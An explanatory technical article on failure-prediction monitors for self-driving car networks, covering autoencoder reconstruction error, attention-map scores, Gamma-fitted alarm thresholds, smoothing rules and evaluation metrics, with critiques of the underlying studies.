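# Autoencoder reconstruction error and attention-map signals as misbehaviour predictors for self-driving cars: how they work and where they fail

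## Background: predicting a driving failure from normal driving alone

A misbehaviour predictor is a program that runs alongside the neural network steering a self-driving car and raises an alarm when the car seems about to crash or leave the road. The alarm has to come a few seconds before the failure so that a human driver or a fallback system can take over. Researchers also call the predictor a monitor or a failure predictor.

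Two monitors from a group around Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella are designed to predict driving failures after learning only from recordings of trouble-free driving. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) introduced SelfOracle, which scores each camera image by how badly an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress an image and redraw it) reproduces it. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead scores the attention map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the steering.

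### The network under watch

The driving network in most of these experiments descends from DAVE-2, which the chip maker Nvidia built to steer a real car from a single front camera. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, collected about 72 hours of driving, most of it in central New Jersey. They paired the camera images with the human driver's steering commands but did not label lane markings or road edges. Training adjusted the weights to minimise the mean squared error, the average of (f(x) − y)² over all images x, where f(x) is the network's steering command and y is the human's. The network has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters: a fixed normalisation layer, five convolutional layers that extract visual features, and three fully connected layers that turn those features into a steering value.

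Training a network to imitate recorded human driving is called behavioural cloning, or imitation learning. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so their recordings show little about how to return to it, and a network trained only on those recordings slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images from two side cameras, along with artificially shifted and rotated views, and labelled each one with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds.

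In the monitoring papers, the network takes an image and outputs a steering angle between −25° (full left) and +25° (full right). Stocco and colleagues trained their own versions on 124,638 images from laps they drove in a simulator. The DAVE-2 in these papers is one of those versions, and it has five fully connected layers, while the Nvidia network that drove in New Jersey had three.

It is also only one way to build a self-driving car. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) distinguish such end-to-end networks from multi-module systems, which divide the work between perception, prediction, planning and control. They leave multi-module systems to future work. In a post on PilotNet, its name for this line of networks, NVIDIA suggests using one as a layer in a car with other sensors and maps, not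 just as a standalone driver.

### What counts as a misbehaviour

A person can't check a steering angle just by looking at the input image, as they could check a network's reading of a handwritten digit. Stocco and colleagues give two reasons in the SelfOracle paper: nobody generally knows the best angle for a new stretch of road, and even if somebody did, it would be hard to decide beforehand how large a deviation counts as an error. For example, DAVE-2's training label for a shifted image steers the car back in two seconds, but an angle that took three seconds might serve just as well. One poor angle may also do no harm, while a series of slightly poor ones can take the car off the road.

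*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a model's error on recorded images predicts the quality of its actual driving. It found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive, although better validation images and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls the standard squared-error measure a crude one for safe driving.

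Failure therefore has to be defined by the car's behaviour rather than by the steering angle. For Stocco and colleagues, a misbehaviour occurs when the whole system violates its requirements because of the network's output. Jerky steering could qualify under that wording, but they restricted their SelfOracle study to collisions and "out-of-bound episodes", in which the car leaves the road, so a car could weave about its lane for a whole lap without misbehaving. Nvidia's engineers had used a stricter limit in their own simulation tests, counting a human intervention whenever the car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre.

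### Learning without examples of failure

It is hard to build a predictor by training a classifier on thousands of crashes, because the conditions behind future crashes are unknown at training time. If engineers knew them, they would use them to train a better driving network. Riccio (2020), in a survey of research on testing machine-learning systems, similarly notes that developers cannot foresee every deployment context, so someone has to monitor the system in the field. Crash data was also missing from the public driving-image datasets that Stocco and colleagues considered, which contained no crashes or road departures.

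The monitor receives only nominal driving, with no examples of the failures it has to predict. Nominal driving means driving in the conditions in which the driving network was trained, here sunny simulated tracks. The monitor computes a score for every nominal image, and the designer sets an alarm threshold near the top of the range of these scores. The target false alarm rate, ε, is the share of nominal scores that may exceed the threshold.

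A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. In the ThirdEye paper, Stocco and colleagues treat three seconds as enough to avoid a failure, based on earlier work in the same simulator. The simulated car, driving at 30 mph, covers about 40 metres in that time. The monitor must also miss few failures and raise few false alarms, but lowering the threshold to catch more failures produces more false alarms. Stocco and colleagues consider a miss much worse than a false alarm, because a miss can mean a fatal crash while a false alarm annoys the driver. That seems right for a warning light. If the alarm triggers an automatic stop in traffic, however, a false alarm could also be dangerous, and tests on a track without traffic can't measure that danger.

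### Two causes of failure, two kinds of access

A driving network can fail because its surroundings differ from the data on which it trained, such as snow for a network trained in sunshine. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A network can also fail on an ordinary road because of a mistake in its development, such as wrong labels, too little data or a badly chosen learning rate. Riccio notes that the program code may contain no bug in such a case, since the fault entered through training. The ThirdEye paper takes this distinction from SOTIF, an international standard on the safety of road-vehicle functions, which uses the terms external unknown and internal uncertain conditions.

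Researchers can produce both causes on purpose. They create the external kind by changing the weather or the light. For the internal kind, Stocco and colleagues used mutants, which are copies of DAVE-2 with a deliberate training or design fault. They took these from DeepCrime, a mutation-testing tool, discarded the ones that failed consistently from the start, and kept 20 that could drive for a while in sunshine before failing.

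A black-box monitor has access only to the driving network's inputs and outputs. SelfOracle is a black-box monitor that uses only the camera image, so an engineer can attach it to any camera-based driving network without modifying that network. A white-box monitor also uses the network's internal computation. ThirdEye needs the trained network itself because it calculates how the steering output would change with each pixel.

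Calling SelfOracle "black-box" slightly overstates its independence, because its autoencoder has to train on the same images as the driving network, which an outsider with only the finished car would not have. Grewal and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the SelfOracle paper, say in a footnote that "data-box" would be more accurate, but keep "black-box" for simplicity. ThirdEye also depends on the training images. It starts by computing an attention map for each one and uses those maps to set its alarm threshold, although Stocco and colleagues list freedom from the training data among its advantages.

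### The Udacity simulator

Nearly all the evidence comes from a driving simulator that the online-education company Udacity released for its self-driving course. It runs on the Unity game engine and has one mode in which a person drives while the program records images and steering, and another in which an external network drives. Stocco and colleagues added a third track, a day-night cycle, and rain, snow and fog, each with adjustable intensity. They also added a collision detector. Whenever the car's body touches anything other than the road, the simulator logs a crash or a road departure and moves the car to the next waypoint, so one run can yield many failures.

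Crashing real cars on purpose is expensive and dangerous, and two real snowstorms are never the same, while a simulated one can be repeated at 10% and then at 20% of full intensity. It is less clear how far the simulated results carry over to real cars. Stocco and colleagues defend the simulator by citing a 2020 comparison by Fitash Ul Haq and others, in which simulated images gave prediction errors similar to those on real images. But Codevilla and colleagues found that prediction error is an unreliable guide to driving, so the comparison supports the realism of the images more than the realism of the failures. The Udacity experiments test lane keeping, whereas CARLA, another simulator, mostly models city streets with fixed and moving obstacles. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise beyond Udacity and the few driving systems they tried.

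### Scoring the alarms

To score a monitor, researchers cut each recorded drive into windows, short runs of consecutive frames, and label each window by whether a failure follows shortly after. Each window falls into one of four cells. The counts below are the SelfOracle paper's totals over three driving networks, with ε at 5%, for its variational autoencoder (VAE), the type of autoencoder that most later work uses.

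| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **A failure follows** | 405 true positives (TP) | 121 false negatives (FN) |
| **No failure follows** | 1,027 false positives (FP) | 7,622 true negatives (TN) |

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor predicted: TP / (TP + FN) = 405 / 526, or 77%. Precision is the share of alarms that were right: TP / (TP + FP) = 405 / 1,432, or 28%. The false positive rate is the share of safe windows that raised an alarm: FP / (FP + TN) = 1,027 / 8,649, or 12%.

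The same alarms have a false positive rate of 12% but a precision of only 28%, because safe windows outnumber failure windows by about sixteen to one. Even a small share of the safe windows therefore produces more alarms than all the failures together. The count of false alarms is also lenient, since Stocco and colleagues left out any that came directly after a first one, reasoning that the car would already have handed over control.

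The F3 score combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

In terms of counts, F3 is 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP), so one missed failure counts as much as nine false alarms. The monitor in the table has an F3 of 0.66. Its F1, the more common score, which weights the two errors equally, is 0.41. F3 also depends on how many safe windows the test contains. A monitor that raised an alarm on every window in the table would still score 0.38, and it would score higher with fewer safe windows.

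All of these numbers hold for one threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it (AUC-ROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen window before a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. Because failures are rare, Stocco and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PRC). Guessing yields an AUC-PRC equal to the share of windows that precede a failure, which is about 0.06 with the table's counts. SelfOracle's VAE reached an AUC-ROC of 0.92 and an AUC-PRC of 0.32.

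Precision is hard to compare between papers. The false alarms in the SelfOracle table come from tracks with added rain, snow, fog or darkness. Stocco and colleagues write in the ThirdEye paper that they measured false positives in nominal simulations, but later write that they measured precision in anomalous conditions. These statements are hard to reconcile, and Grewal and colleagues repeat both. Recall is safer to compare, since it involves only the windows before failures.

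### Two assumptions

SelfOracle rests on the assumption that an unusual image signals a coming failure. Stocco and colleagues illustrate this with four laps by DAVE-2. The autoencoder's error stays low in sunshine. It rises moderately in light rain, as the car stops following the middle of the road, and falls again when the sun returns. It crosses the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drives off the road.

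ThirdEye replaces the image with the attention map, on the assumption that an unusual map signals a coming failure. In Stocco and colleagues' example, the map for normal driving has two main clusters along the lanes. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of the attention has moved to the background.

Each assumption contains two claims: that the score rises when conditions differ from training, and that the car fails soon afterwards. Fitting a monitor to nominal data can support the first claim but provides no evidence for the second, because the autoencoder and the driving network are different networks and may generalise differently. A car can cope with snow that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, and a badly trained driving network can miss a bend on a sunny road that the autoencoder reconstructs well. ThirdEye partly avoids this mismatch by taking its signal from the driving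 network itself, but its threshold also comes from nominal driving, so only tests with actual failures can establish whether an unusual attention map predicts one.

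## Reconstruction error: how an autoencoder scores a camera image

SelfOracle computes a reconstruction error for each frame from the car's front camera, a single number that measures how much the autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original frame.

### From a frame to a number

A colour image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. DAVE-2 receives three-channel images 66 pixels high and 200 pixels wide, so each image contains 39,600 numbers. The first half of an autoencoder, the encoder f, turns an image x of D numbers into a code z = f(x) of Z numbers. The second half, the decoder g, turns the code back into an image x′ = g(z) of the original size. Stocco and colleagues note that Z is usually much smaller than D, so the code loses detail and x′ only approximates x.

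The reconstruction error e is the mean squared difference between the two images:

e = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels. x[c][i, j] is the value of channel c at column i and row j of the camera image, and x′[c][i, j] is the corresponding value in the redrawing. The sum Σ runs over all columns, rows and channels, and dividing by WHC turns it into an average.

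Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling and gives large differences extra weight. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). If the redrawing is off by 0.1 at every pixel, e is 0.01. It is also 0.01 if 99% of the pixels are perfect and the other 1% are black instead of white. The formula treats every position alike, so a patch of sky counts as much as a lane marking of the same area.

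In the October 2019 preprint of the SelfOracle paper, Stocco and colleagues mark reconstruction errors of 0.0137, 0.0267 and 0.0588 on their plot of DAVE-2's four laps and draw the alarm threshold at 0.025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the lowest error corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 0.12 per pixel and the highest to about 0.24. Even the lowest is well above zero, so an alarm means only that the reconstruction is worse than usual. SelfOracle averages the errors of recent frames and compares that average with the threshold.

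### Why unfamiliar scenes should score higher

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimize the average error over nominal images. It needs no labels, because each image is its own target. The decoder's weights can store what nearly all the images share, such as a clear sky, so the code only needs to carry what changes between frames, such as the curve of the road or the car's position in the lane.

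A new frame from a sunny track differs from the training frames mostly in the ways they differ from each other, so the code can describe it and the error stays low. A snowy frame differs in other ways. Training gave the code no way to record where the snowflakes are, and the decoder has never had to produce a white roadside, so the reconstruction should look too much like a clear road.

Training an autoencoder doesn't guarantee high reconstruction error on unfamiliar images. The training objective includes only nominal images and has no term that raises the error on others, so the autoencoder may also reconstruct some unfamiliar images well, and those would raise no alarm. Stocco and colleagues call high error on unfamiliar images their "main working assumption", and they point to the success of autoencoders as anomaly detectors in other fields, including surveillance video and robot-assisted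 feeding.

The size of the code affects how far apart the errors on familiar and unfamiliar images can be. If Z were equal to D, the autoencoder could copy every image, sunny or snowy, with zero error. If the code were a single number, the decoder could produce only a narrow range of average-looking roads, so the error would be high even on sunny frames and the extra error from snow would be harder to notice. A useful code is large enough to reconstruct nominal scenes but too small to reconstruct much else. A designer who has only nominal images can check that the error on them is low, but not that it will rise in snow. The SelfOracle paper gives no code size for its autoencoders and refers readers to the published software for details.

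The training images also determine which views an autoencoder reconstructs well. Stocco and colleagues added images from the car's left and right cameras to help the autoencoders generalise. They also altered 60% of the inputs, for example by flipping or shifting them, adding shadows or changing the brightness. The more varied training set should prevent some false alarms over harmless changes of light, but it may also weaken the warning signal. A side-camera image looks like the view from a car that has drifted out of position, which is why Nvidia's engineers used such images to teach DAVE-2 how to recover. An autoencoder that reconstructs those views well is likely to produce a low error when the car is drifting off a sunny road.

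### The five reconstructors

Stocco and colleagues tried five networks in this role and call them reconstructors. Four are autoencoders from a public guide to Keras, a software library for building neural networks, so their designs are general-purpose.

The simple autoencoder has a single hidden layer, which holds the code. Each code number connects to every pixel and so controls one fixed pattern across the whole image. The reconstruction is a blend of these patterns. If the layers only multiply and add, the best such autoencoder is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a set of images. Blending fixed patterns works well for layouts that recur in the same place but less well for things that move, because a kerb that shifts ten pixels sideways needs a different blend.

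The deep autoencoder has five fully connected layers. The extra layers let the numbers in the code interact, so changing one of them can bend the road in the reconstructed image, whereas in the simple autoencoder it can only strengthen or weaken a fixed pattern. The deep autoencoder can therefore represent more complicated variation with a code of the same size. But neither design has built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so both could learn equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way.

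The convolutional autoencoder uses the layout of the image. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across the picture, so a filter can detect a lane edge wherever it appears. Max-pooling layers between them keep only the strongest response in each small block, which shrinks the image and loses the exact position within the block. The design suits pictures, and Stocco and colleagues note that it trains faster than fully connected layers. It may work less well in a monitor, because filters that can redraw edges and textures anywhere may also be able to redraw those of an unfamiliar scene.

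In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. During training, the program randomly samples a code from that range, and the decoder reconstructs the image from it. The training loss also penalises codes that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The sampling and the penalty together push the decoder to produce similar images from nearby codes, so the model learns a continuous range of plausible roads. As a result, the reconstructions tend to be blurred, and fine texture adds to the error even on a sunny day.

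The fifth reconstructor is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next. Stocco and colleagues' version has two LSTM layers and one convolutional layer. It predicts the current frame from the k frames before it. The score comes from the same formula, with the prediction as x′. The paper's example uses k = 3, which covers roughly a quarter of a second at the simulator's 10 to 13 frames per second. The LSTM can represent motion, which the four single-image autoencoders can't, so its error may rise when the view changes abruptly, even if each frame looks ordinary on its own. However, steady fog also appears in the earlier frames, so the network may be able to reproduce it in its prediction, which would keep the error low.

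The more elaborate designs did not do better overall. The VAE and the simple autoencoder predicted the most failures in the driving tests, and the convolutional autoencoder and the LSTM predicted few at the thresholds used.

### Two earlier checks on driving images

Earlier systems than SelfOracle also compared incoming images with the training data. In *DeepRoad* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed that a driving system should validate its camera images, much as a web application rejects malformed input.

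Their check measures how far an image is from the training images instead of reconstructing it. It passes the image through VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, and extracts two kinds of features. The content features form a matrix F, in which each row lists one filter's responses across the image. The style features form a matrix G = F · Fᵀ, computed using the F of another layer. Each entry of G measures how strongly two filters respond at the same places, so G describes the image's texture but not where anything is. PCA then reduces all these features to three numbers, so each image becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The score is the mean distance from the new image to the nearest 100 of 600 randomly chosen training images.

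With a distance threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Some of this separation may come from differences in camera and location, because the sunny images came from the same Udacity collection of real driving as the training images, while the rainy and snowy ones came from YouTube videos. When Zhang and colleagues applied PCA directly to the pixels, without VGGNet, the rainy and snowy images were no longer separate from the training images. SelfOracle also compares pixels, but it compares each image with its own reconstruction, so two sunny frames of different bends don't need to resemble each other.

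Because DeepRoad's code was not public, Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version as a baseline for SelfOracle. They increased the sample to 3,000 training images, averaged the 500 smallest distances, and ran the check in place of the autoencoder.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, used a monitor, which they call a "supervisor", that was closer to SelfOracle's design. They trained a VAE on simulated images of a sunny highway and tested it on three sets: new sunny highway images, the same images with fog added, and 488 images of city streets.

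Their score was based on likelihood, the probability that the trained model assigns to an image. A VAE can't compute this exactly, but it provides a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of codes that the encoder gives for image x, and E averages over codes drawn from it. p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the image given a code. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from p(z), the standard distribution. Henriksson and colleagues used the negative of this bound as the anomaly score. If the decoder treats pixel errors as normally distributed with a fixed spread, the negative of the first term is the squared reconstruction error, apart from constants. Their score then combines that error with a penalty for an unusual code. SelfOracle uses only the error, even when its reconstructor is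 a VAE.

The VAE separated both the foggy and the city images from the sunny highway perfectly, with an AUC-ROC of 1. Stocco and colleagues call this evaluation unrealistic because city scenes are so different from a highway, but they don't mention the fog test, which used the same road as the nominal images. Their objection also doesn't fit the scores, since Henriksson and colleagues found the city images harder to tell from the sunny highway than the foggy ones. Their stronger objection is that weather usually worsens gradually. SelfOracle's tests included light rain and thin fog, where a monitor has to separate slightly unusual conditions from those that cause failures. Henriksson and colleagues had no car driving through their images, so the perfect score measures how well the VAE detected fog, not whether a driving network would have failed in it.

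### A score without the driving network

SelfOracle computes its score from the camera image alone, so Stocco and colleagues could use it with very different driving networks without changing them. They tested it with DAVE-2, with a smaller convolutional network called Epoch, and with Chauffeur, which predicts steering from features of the previous 100 frames.

Keeping the monitor separate also avoids a problem with steering networks of this kind, which output an angle but no probability. An image classifier does output probabilities, which Henriksson and colleagues used as a warning signal. They got an AUC-ROC of 0.857 when they mixed in pictures from another dataset.

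Stocco and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as an estimate of the driving network's confidence. It can estimate this only indirectly, because the autoencoder and the driving network share training data and should both do badly on a scene missing from it. This link is a little uncertain because the two versions of the SelfOracle paper disagree about the data. The preprint says the driving networks trained on 41,546 images from the centre camera, while the published version gives exactly three times as many, 124,638, from all three cameras. If the preprint is right, the autoencoders learned from side views that the driving networks never received.

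Even when trained on identical images, the two networks learn different tasks. DAVE-2's training penalises only steering errors, so the network can learn to give the sky almost no weight. The autoencoder's training penalises reconstruction errors in the sky and on the road equally. An unusual sky can therefore raise the score without affecting the steering, while a worn lane marking may disrupt the steering but barely change the score.

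Henriksson and colleagues describe a catch-22 in using one deep network to supervise another, since the supervisor may be no more trustworthy than the network it checks. They also note that safety engineers often install two independent components for the same function. This redundancy works best when the components fail in different situations. SelfOracle's autoencoder, however, has to reconstruct images poorly in the same situations where the driving network performs poorly.

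The quality of a monitor that does read the driving network can depend on how well that network has been trained. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up to Henriksson and colleagues' work, tested two supervisors on image classifiers at different stages of training and found that the supervisors' performance rose almost linearly with the classifier's. SelfOracle avoids this weakness because it doesn't read the driving network, but that also means a sunny frame gets the same score whether a healthy DAVE-2 or a faulty mutant is driving. The score can differ only after the mutant has steered the car somewhere with a different view, and by then there may be little time left for a warning.

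## From score to alarm: smoothing and the Gamma threshold

SelfOracle and ThirdEye raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold θ, which is set from a target false alarm rate ε. The designer collects scores from nominal driving, fits a Gamma distribution to them, and chooses θ so that a share ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. In symbols, θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε), where F(x) is the fitted probability of a score no larger than x. Most of the experiments set ε to 5% or 1%.

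The SelfOracle paper uses θ for the threshold, while the ThirdEye paper uses γ for the threshold and θ for a parameter of the Gamma distribution.

### Why the threshold comes from a fitted curve

*Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020), a short summary of the SelfOracle work, explains why SelfOracle fits a Gamma curve to the nominal scores instead of taking the value that 5% of them exceed. High errors are rare in nominal driving, so few or no scores lie above a high threshold, and counting them can give an estimated false alarm rate of zero. If the largest of 1,000 nominal errors were 0.07, the count would be zero for thresholds of both 0.08 and 0.2. The tail of a Gamma curve approaches zero without reaching it, so the curve gives a different small probability for each threshold.

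This matters more when ε is small or scores are few. SelfOracle's training set has 124,638 images, so about 6,200 errors lie in the top 5% and 1,250 in the top 1%, enough to count. At ε = 0.01%, which the SelfOracle paper mentions as an example, only about 12 would remain.

ThirdEye had much less data. Stocco and colleagues estimated its thresholds from three sunny laps, one for each group of tests, and scored windows instead of single frames. Grewal and colleagues recorded 11,031 images over two sunny laps in the same simulator. At 15 frames per window, one such lap yields about 370 windows, with 18 in the top 5% and about four in the top 1%. Grewal and colleagues also tried values of ε down to 0.001%, or one window in 100,000, which would occur about once in 270 laps. A threshold that far out depends almost entirely on the shape of the Gamma curve in a region with no scores to check it.

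In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) detect anomalies without a fitted curve. They test an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator, training their autoencoder on 8,160 images and setting aside another 2,040 nominal images as a calibration set. For each new score they compute a p-value, the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as high. A p-value below ε marks the input as anomalous. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with 2,040 images the smallest p-value above zero is about 0.05%, so it can't distinguish between rarer events.

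Their calibration images also avoid a possible bias in SelfOracle, which fits its Gamma curve to errors on the autoencoder's training images. A network usually reconstructs its training images a little better than new ones, even from the same sunny track, so the fitted threshold may be slightly too low for new drives.

### Fitting the curve

The Gamma distribution describes positive quantities whose values bunch together at the low end and trail off to the right. For a reconstruction error e, its density is:

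f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe)

The shape α controls how lopsided the curve is, and a large α makes it almost a symmetrical bell. The rate β stretches or shrinks the curve, and a higher rate concentrates it at smaller errors. Γ(α) is the Gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers and here makes the total probability equal 1. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is (√α)/β.

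Stocco and colleagues choose α and β by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values under which the observed errors would have been most probable. If the n errors are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is:

ℓ(α, β) = n · [α log β − log Γ(α) + (α − 1) · mean(log e) − β · mean(e)]

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = α / mean(e), so the fitted curve always has the same mean as the data. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to α leaves one equation:

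log α − ψ(α) = log(mean(e)) − mean(log e)

Here ψ is the derivative of log Γ. The right-hand side is zero when all the errors are equal and grows as they spread out, so a wide spread leads to a small α. The equation has no closed-form solution, but Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, finds α quickly.

The SelfOracle paper defines β as a rate but mistakenly prints the likelihood and solution for a scale, which is the inverse of a rate. This gives β = mean(e) / α. The paper's own example shows that β should be a rate. For the VAE's errors on the DAVE-2 data, it reports α = 15 and β = 392. If 392 were a scale, the mean error would be 15 × 392 = 5,880, but the errors plotted for DAVE-2's laps are all below 0.1.

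Treating 392 as a rate gives a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038, and a standard deviation of about 0.010. The thresholds below are calculated from the shape (15) and rate (392).

| ε | Threshold θ | θ divided by the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 2.0 |

Cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises the threshold by only about 16%, but it lowered the VAE's recall in the driving tests from 77% to 56%. Many of the failures must therefore have followed scores only slightly above the lower threshold. Below 1%, Stocco and colleagues found that recall and false alarms both came close to zero, which made the predictor useless.

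A threshold can't be copied from one autoencoder to another. For instance, the 0.025 threshold on the plot of DAVE-2's four laps is below the average nominal error in this example, so it presumably comes from a different fit.

### Smoothing the scores

A single frame can get a high score for reasons that hardly affect the driving. Cai and Koutsoukos saw this when their simulated car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. The p-values dropped, then recovered once the sign was behind the car. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2021), which uses the same kind of p-value, also warns that detection from a single example is not robust.

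SelfOracle therefore compares θ with the average of the last k errors. Stocco and colleagues call this an autoregressive filter, a weighted sum of recent values, but they give every frame the same weight 1/k, so it is a moving average. They report that results were not sensitive to k between 4 and 15 frames, or about 0.3 to 1.5 seconds at the simulator's 10 to 13 frames per second. A longer average suppresses more spikes but reacts more slowly, because a sudden rise in the error takes k frames to appear fully in the average.

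ThirdEye divides the scores into windows that don't overlap and reduces each window to its mean or maximum. It applies the rule once a window is full, so with one-second windows, an unusual attention map at the start of a window may not count for almost a second.

The three invented series below, each five frames long, show how the two rules differ.

| | Scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
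| Ordinary driving | 0.036, 0.041, 0.034, 0.039, 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| One-frame spike | 0.036, 0.038, 0.037, 0.075, 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.075 |
| Sustained rise | 0.058, 0.060, 0.057, 0.061, 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.061 |

With the threshold at 0.056, the spike raises an alarm under the maximum rule but not under the mean rule, while the sustained rise triggers both. But 0.056 is the right threshold for single frames, and the maximum rule checks five scores per window. If those scores were independent, about 23% of nominal windows would contain at least one above 0.056. Reducing that to 5% means letting each frame exceed the threshold only about 1% of the time, which works out to a threshold of 0.065 on the fitted curve. The sustained rise peaks at 0.061, so it would no longer raise an alarm under the maximum rule. With 15 independent frames per window, the threshold would be about 0.070.

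Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the real increase is smaller. If all five frames were identical, the maximum would equal each frame's score and the threshold would stay at 0.056.

Stocco and colleagues discuss this trade-off in the ThirdEye paper and conclude that only experiments can decide it. In their experiments, the maximum performed clearly better. It raised average recall from 67% to 99% for ThirdEye's score based on changes between attention maps. They also tested both rules on SelfOracle, where the maximum raised recall from 61% to 86%. Average precision improved in both cases too, so the extra recall did not bring more false alarms per correct one.

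This result is surprising because Stocco and colleagues introduce windows to reduce the effect of single-frame outliers, yet under the maximum rule one outlier determines the score of the whole window. The useful warnings in these tests may have been short spikes that averaging smoothed away. The comparison covers one simulator and DAVE-2 with its mutants, so the maximum may do worse on a real camera, where dirt or glare can spoil single frames.

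Cai and Koutsoukos used a third method, the cumulative sum, which remembers evidence for longer than a fixed window. From each frame they compute a number M that is large when many p-values are small. In its basic form, the running total S is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + M(t−1) − δ)

The constant δ reduces the total S during ordinary driving, and an alarm follows when S exceeds a limit τ. The detector uses the logarithm of M, because M itself becomes very large. A brief disturbance raises S a little before it falls again, while steady rain keeps raising it. The test covered 200 braking episodes, 92 of them with heavier rain than the training data. In one setting, raising τ from 42 to 49 removed both false alarms and increased the average delay by about a tenth of a second, from 17.9 to 19.8 frames. The detector caught all 92 rainy episodes at either limit. However, the search that set δ and τ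 aimed to keep the detection delay short, which requires examples of the rain to be detected. SelfOracle and ThirdEye set their thresholds without such examples.

### Are the scores really Gamma-distributed?

Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma curve for SelfOracle by assuming that the error at each pixel is normally distributed around zero, with a variance that may differ from pixel to pixel. They conclude that the sum of the squared errors follows a Gamma distribution. This is exactly true only if the pixel errors are independent and all have the same variance. If the variances differ, the sum is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which a Gamma curve only approximates.

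The fitted shape α shows how far the errors are from being independent. If the errors were independent and had equal variance, the average of D squared errors would have α = D/2. For an image of 39,600 numbers, α would be 19,800, and the reconstruction error would vary by only about 0.7% from frame to frame. The fitted α of 15 implies a variation of about 26%, as if the image contained only 30 independent numbers. Unequal variances alone could explain this only if almost all of the error came from a few dozen pixels.

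Two other causes are more likely. Pixel errors occur together, since an autoencoder that draws a kerb slightly too far left gets a whole strip of pixels wrong. Some frames are harder to reconstruct than others, so a bend with many trees may have a higher error across the whole image than a straight road under open sky. Neither cause rules out a Gamma-like histogram, but the pixel argument doesn't explain why there should be one.

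Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution for ThirdEye only by noting that the scores are strictly positive. Many other distributions also take only positive values, including the lognormal, which has a heavier tail and would give a higher threshold for a very small ε. Taking the maximum score in each window further weakens the justification, because the maximum of several Gamma-distributed scores does not follow a Gamma distribution.

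The likelihood formula also treats frames as independent, although consecutive frames are nearly identical. SelfOracle's 124,638 training images come from ten laps of each of three tracks, so they show far fewer than 124,638 separate road scenes. The fitted curve can still be roughly right, but it is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent scores.

With ε at 5%, the false alarms may not be spread evenly over a lap. If the autoencoder reconstructs one bridge poorly, most of them may occur there, and the driver would get a false alarm at that bridge on every lap. Averaging over a second doesn't help when the score stays high for the whole crossing.

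### Measured false alarm rates

The SelfOracle experiments included new sunny laps, on which every alarm was false. These are the measured rates over all three driving networks, with Stocco and colleagues' version of the DeepRoad check for comparison:

| Scoring method | Rate at ε = 5% | Rate at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Deep autoencoder | 4.5% | 0.9% |
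| Convolutional autoencoder | 2.2% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0% | 0% |
| DeepRoad check | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Stocco and colleagues call the close match at 5% an empirical validation of the Gamma distribution. The match is much worse at 1%, where the VAE raised only a fifth of the expected alarms. The sunny laps contain 122,432 images, or at most about 4,080 windows of 30 frames, so a rate of 0.2% means roughly eight alarms instead of 41. Having fewer false alarms is harmless in itself, but the threshold was higher than a 1% rate required, which lowers recall. In the DeepRoad check, the rate was four times the target. DeepRoad's score is a distance between images, so even the pixel argument for a Gamma curve doesn't apply to it.

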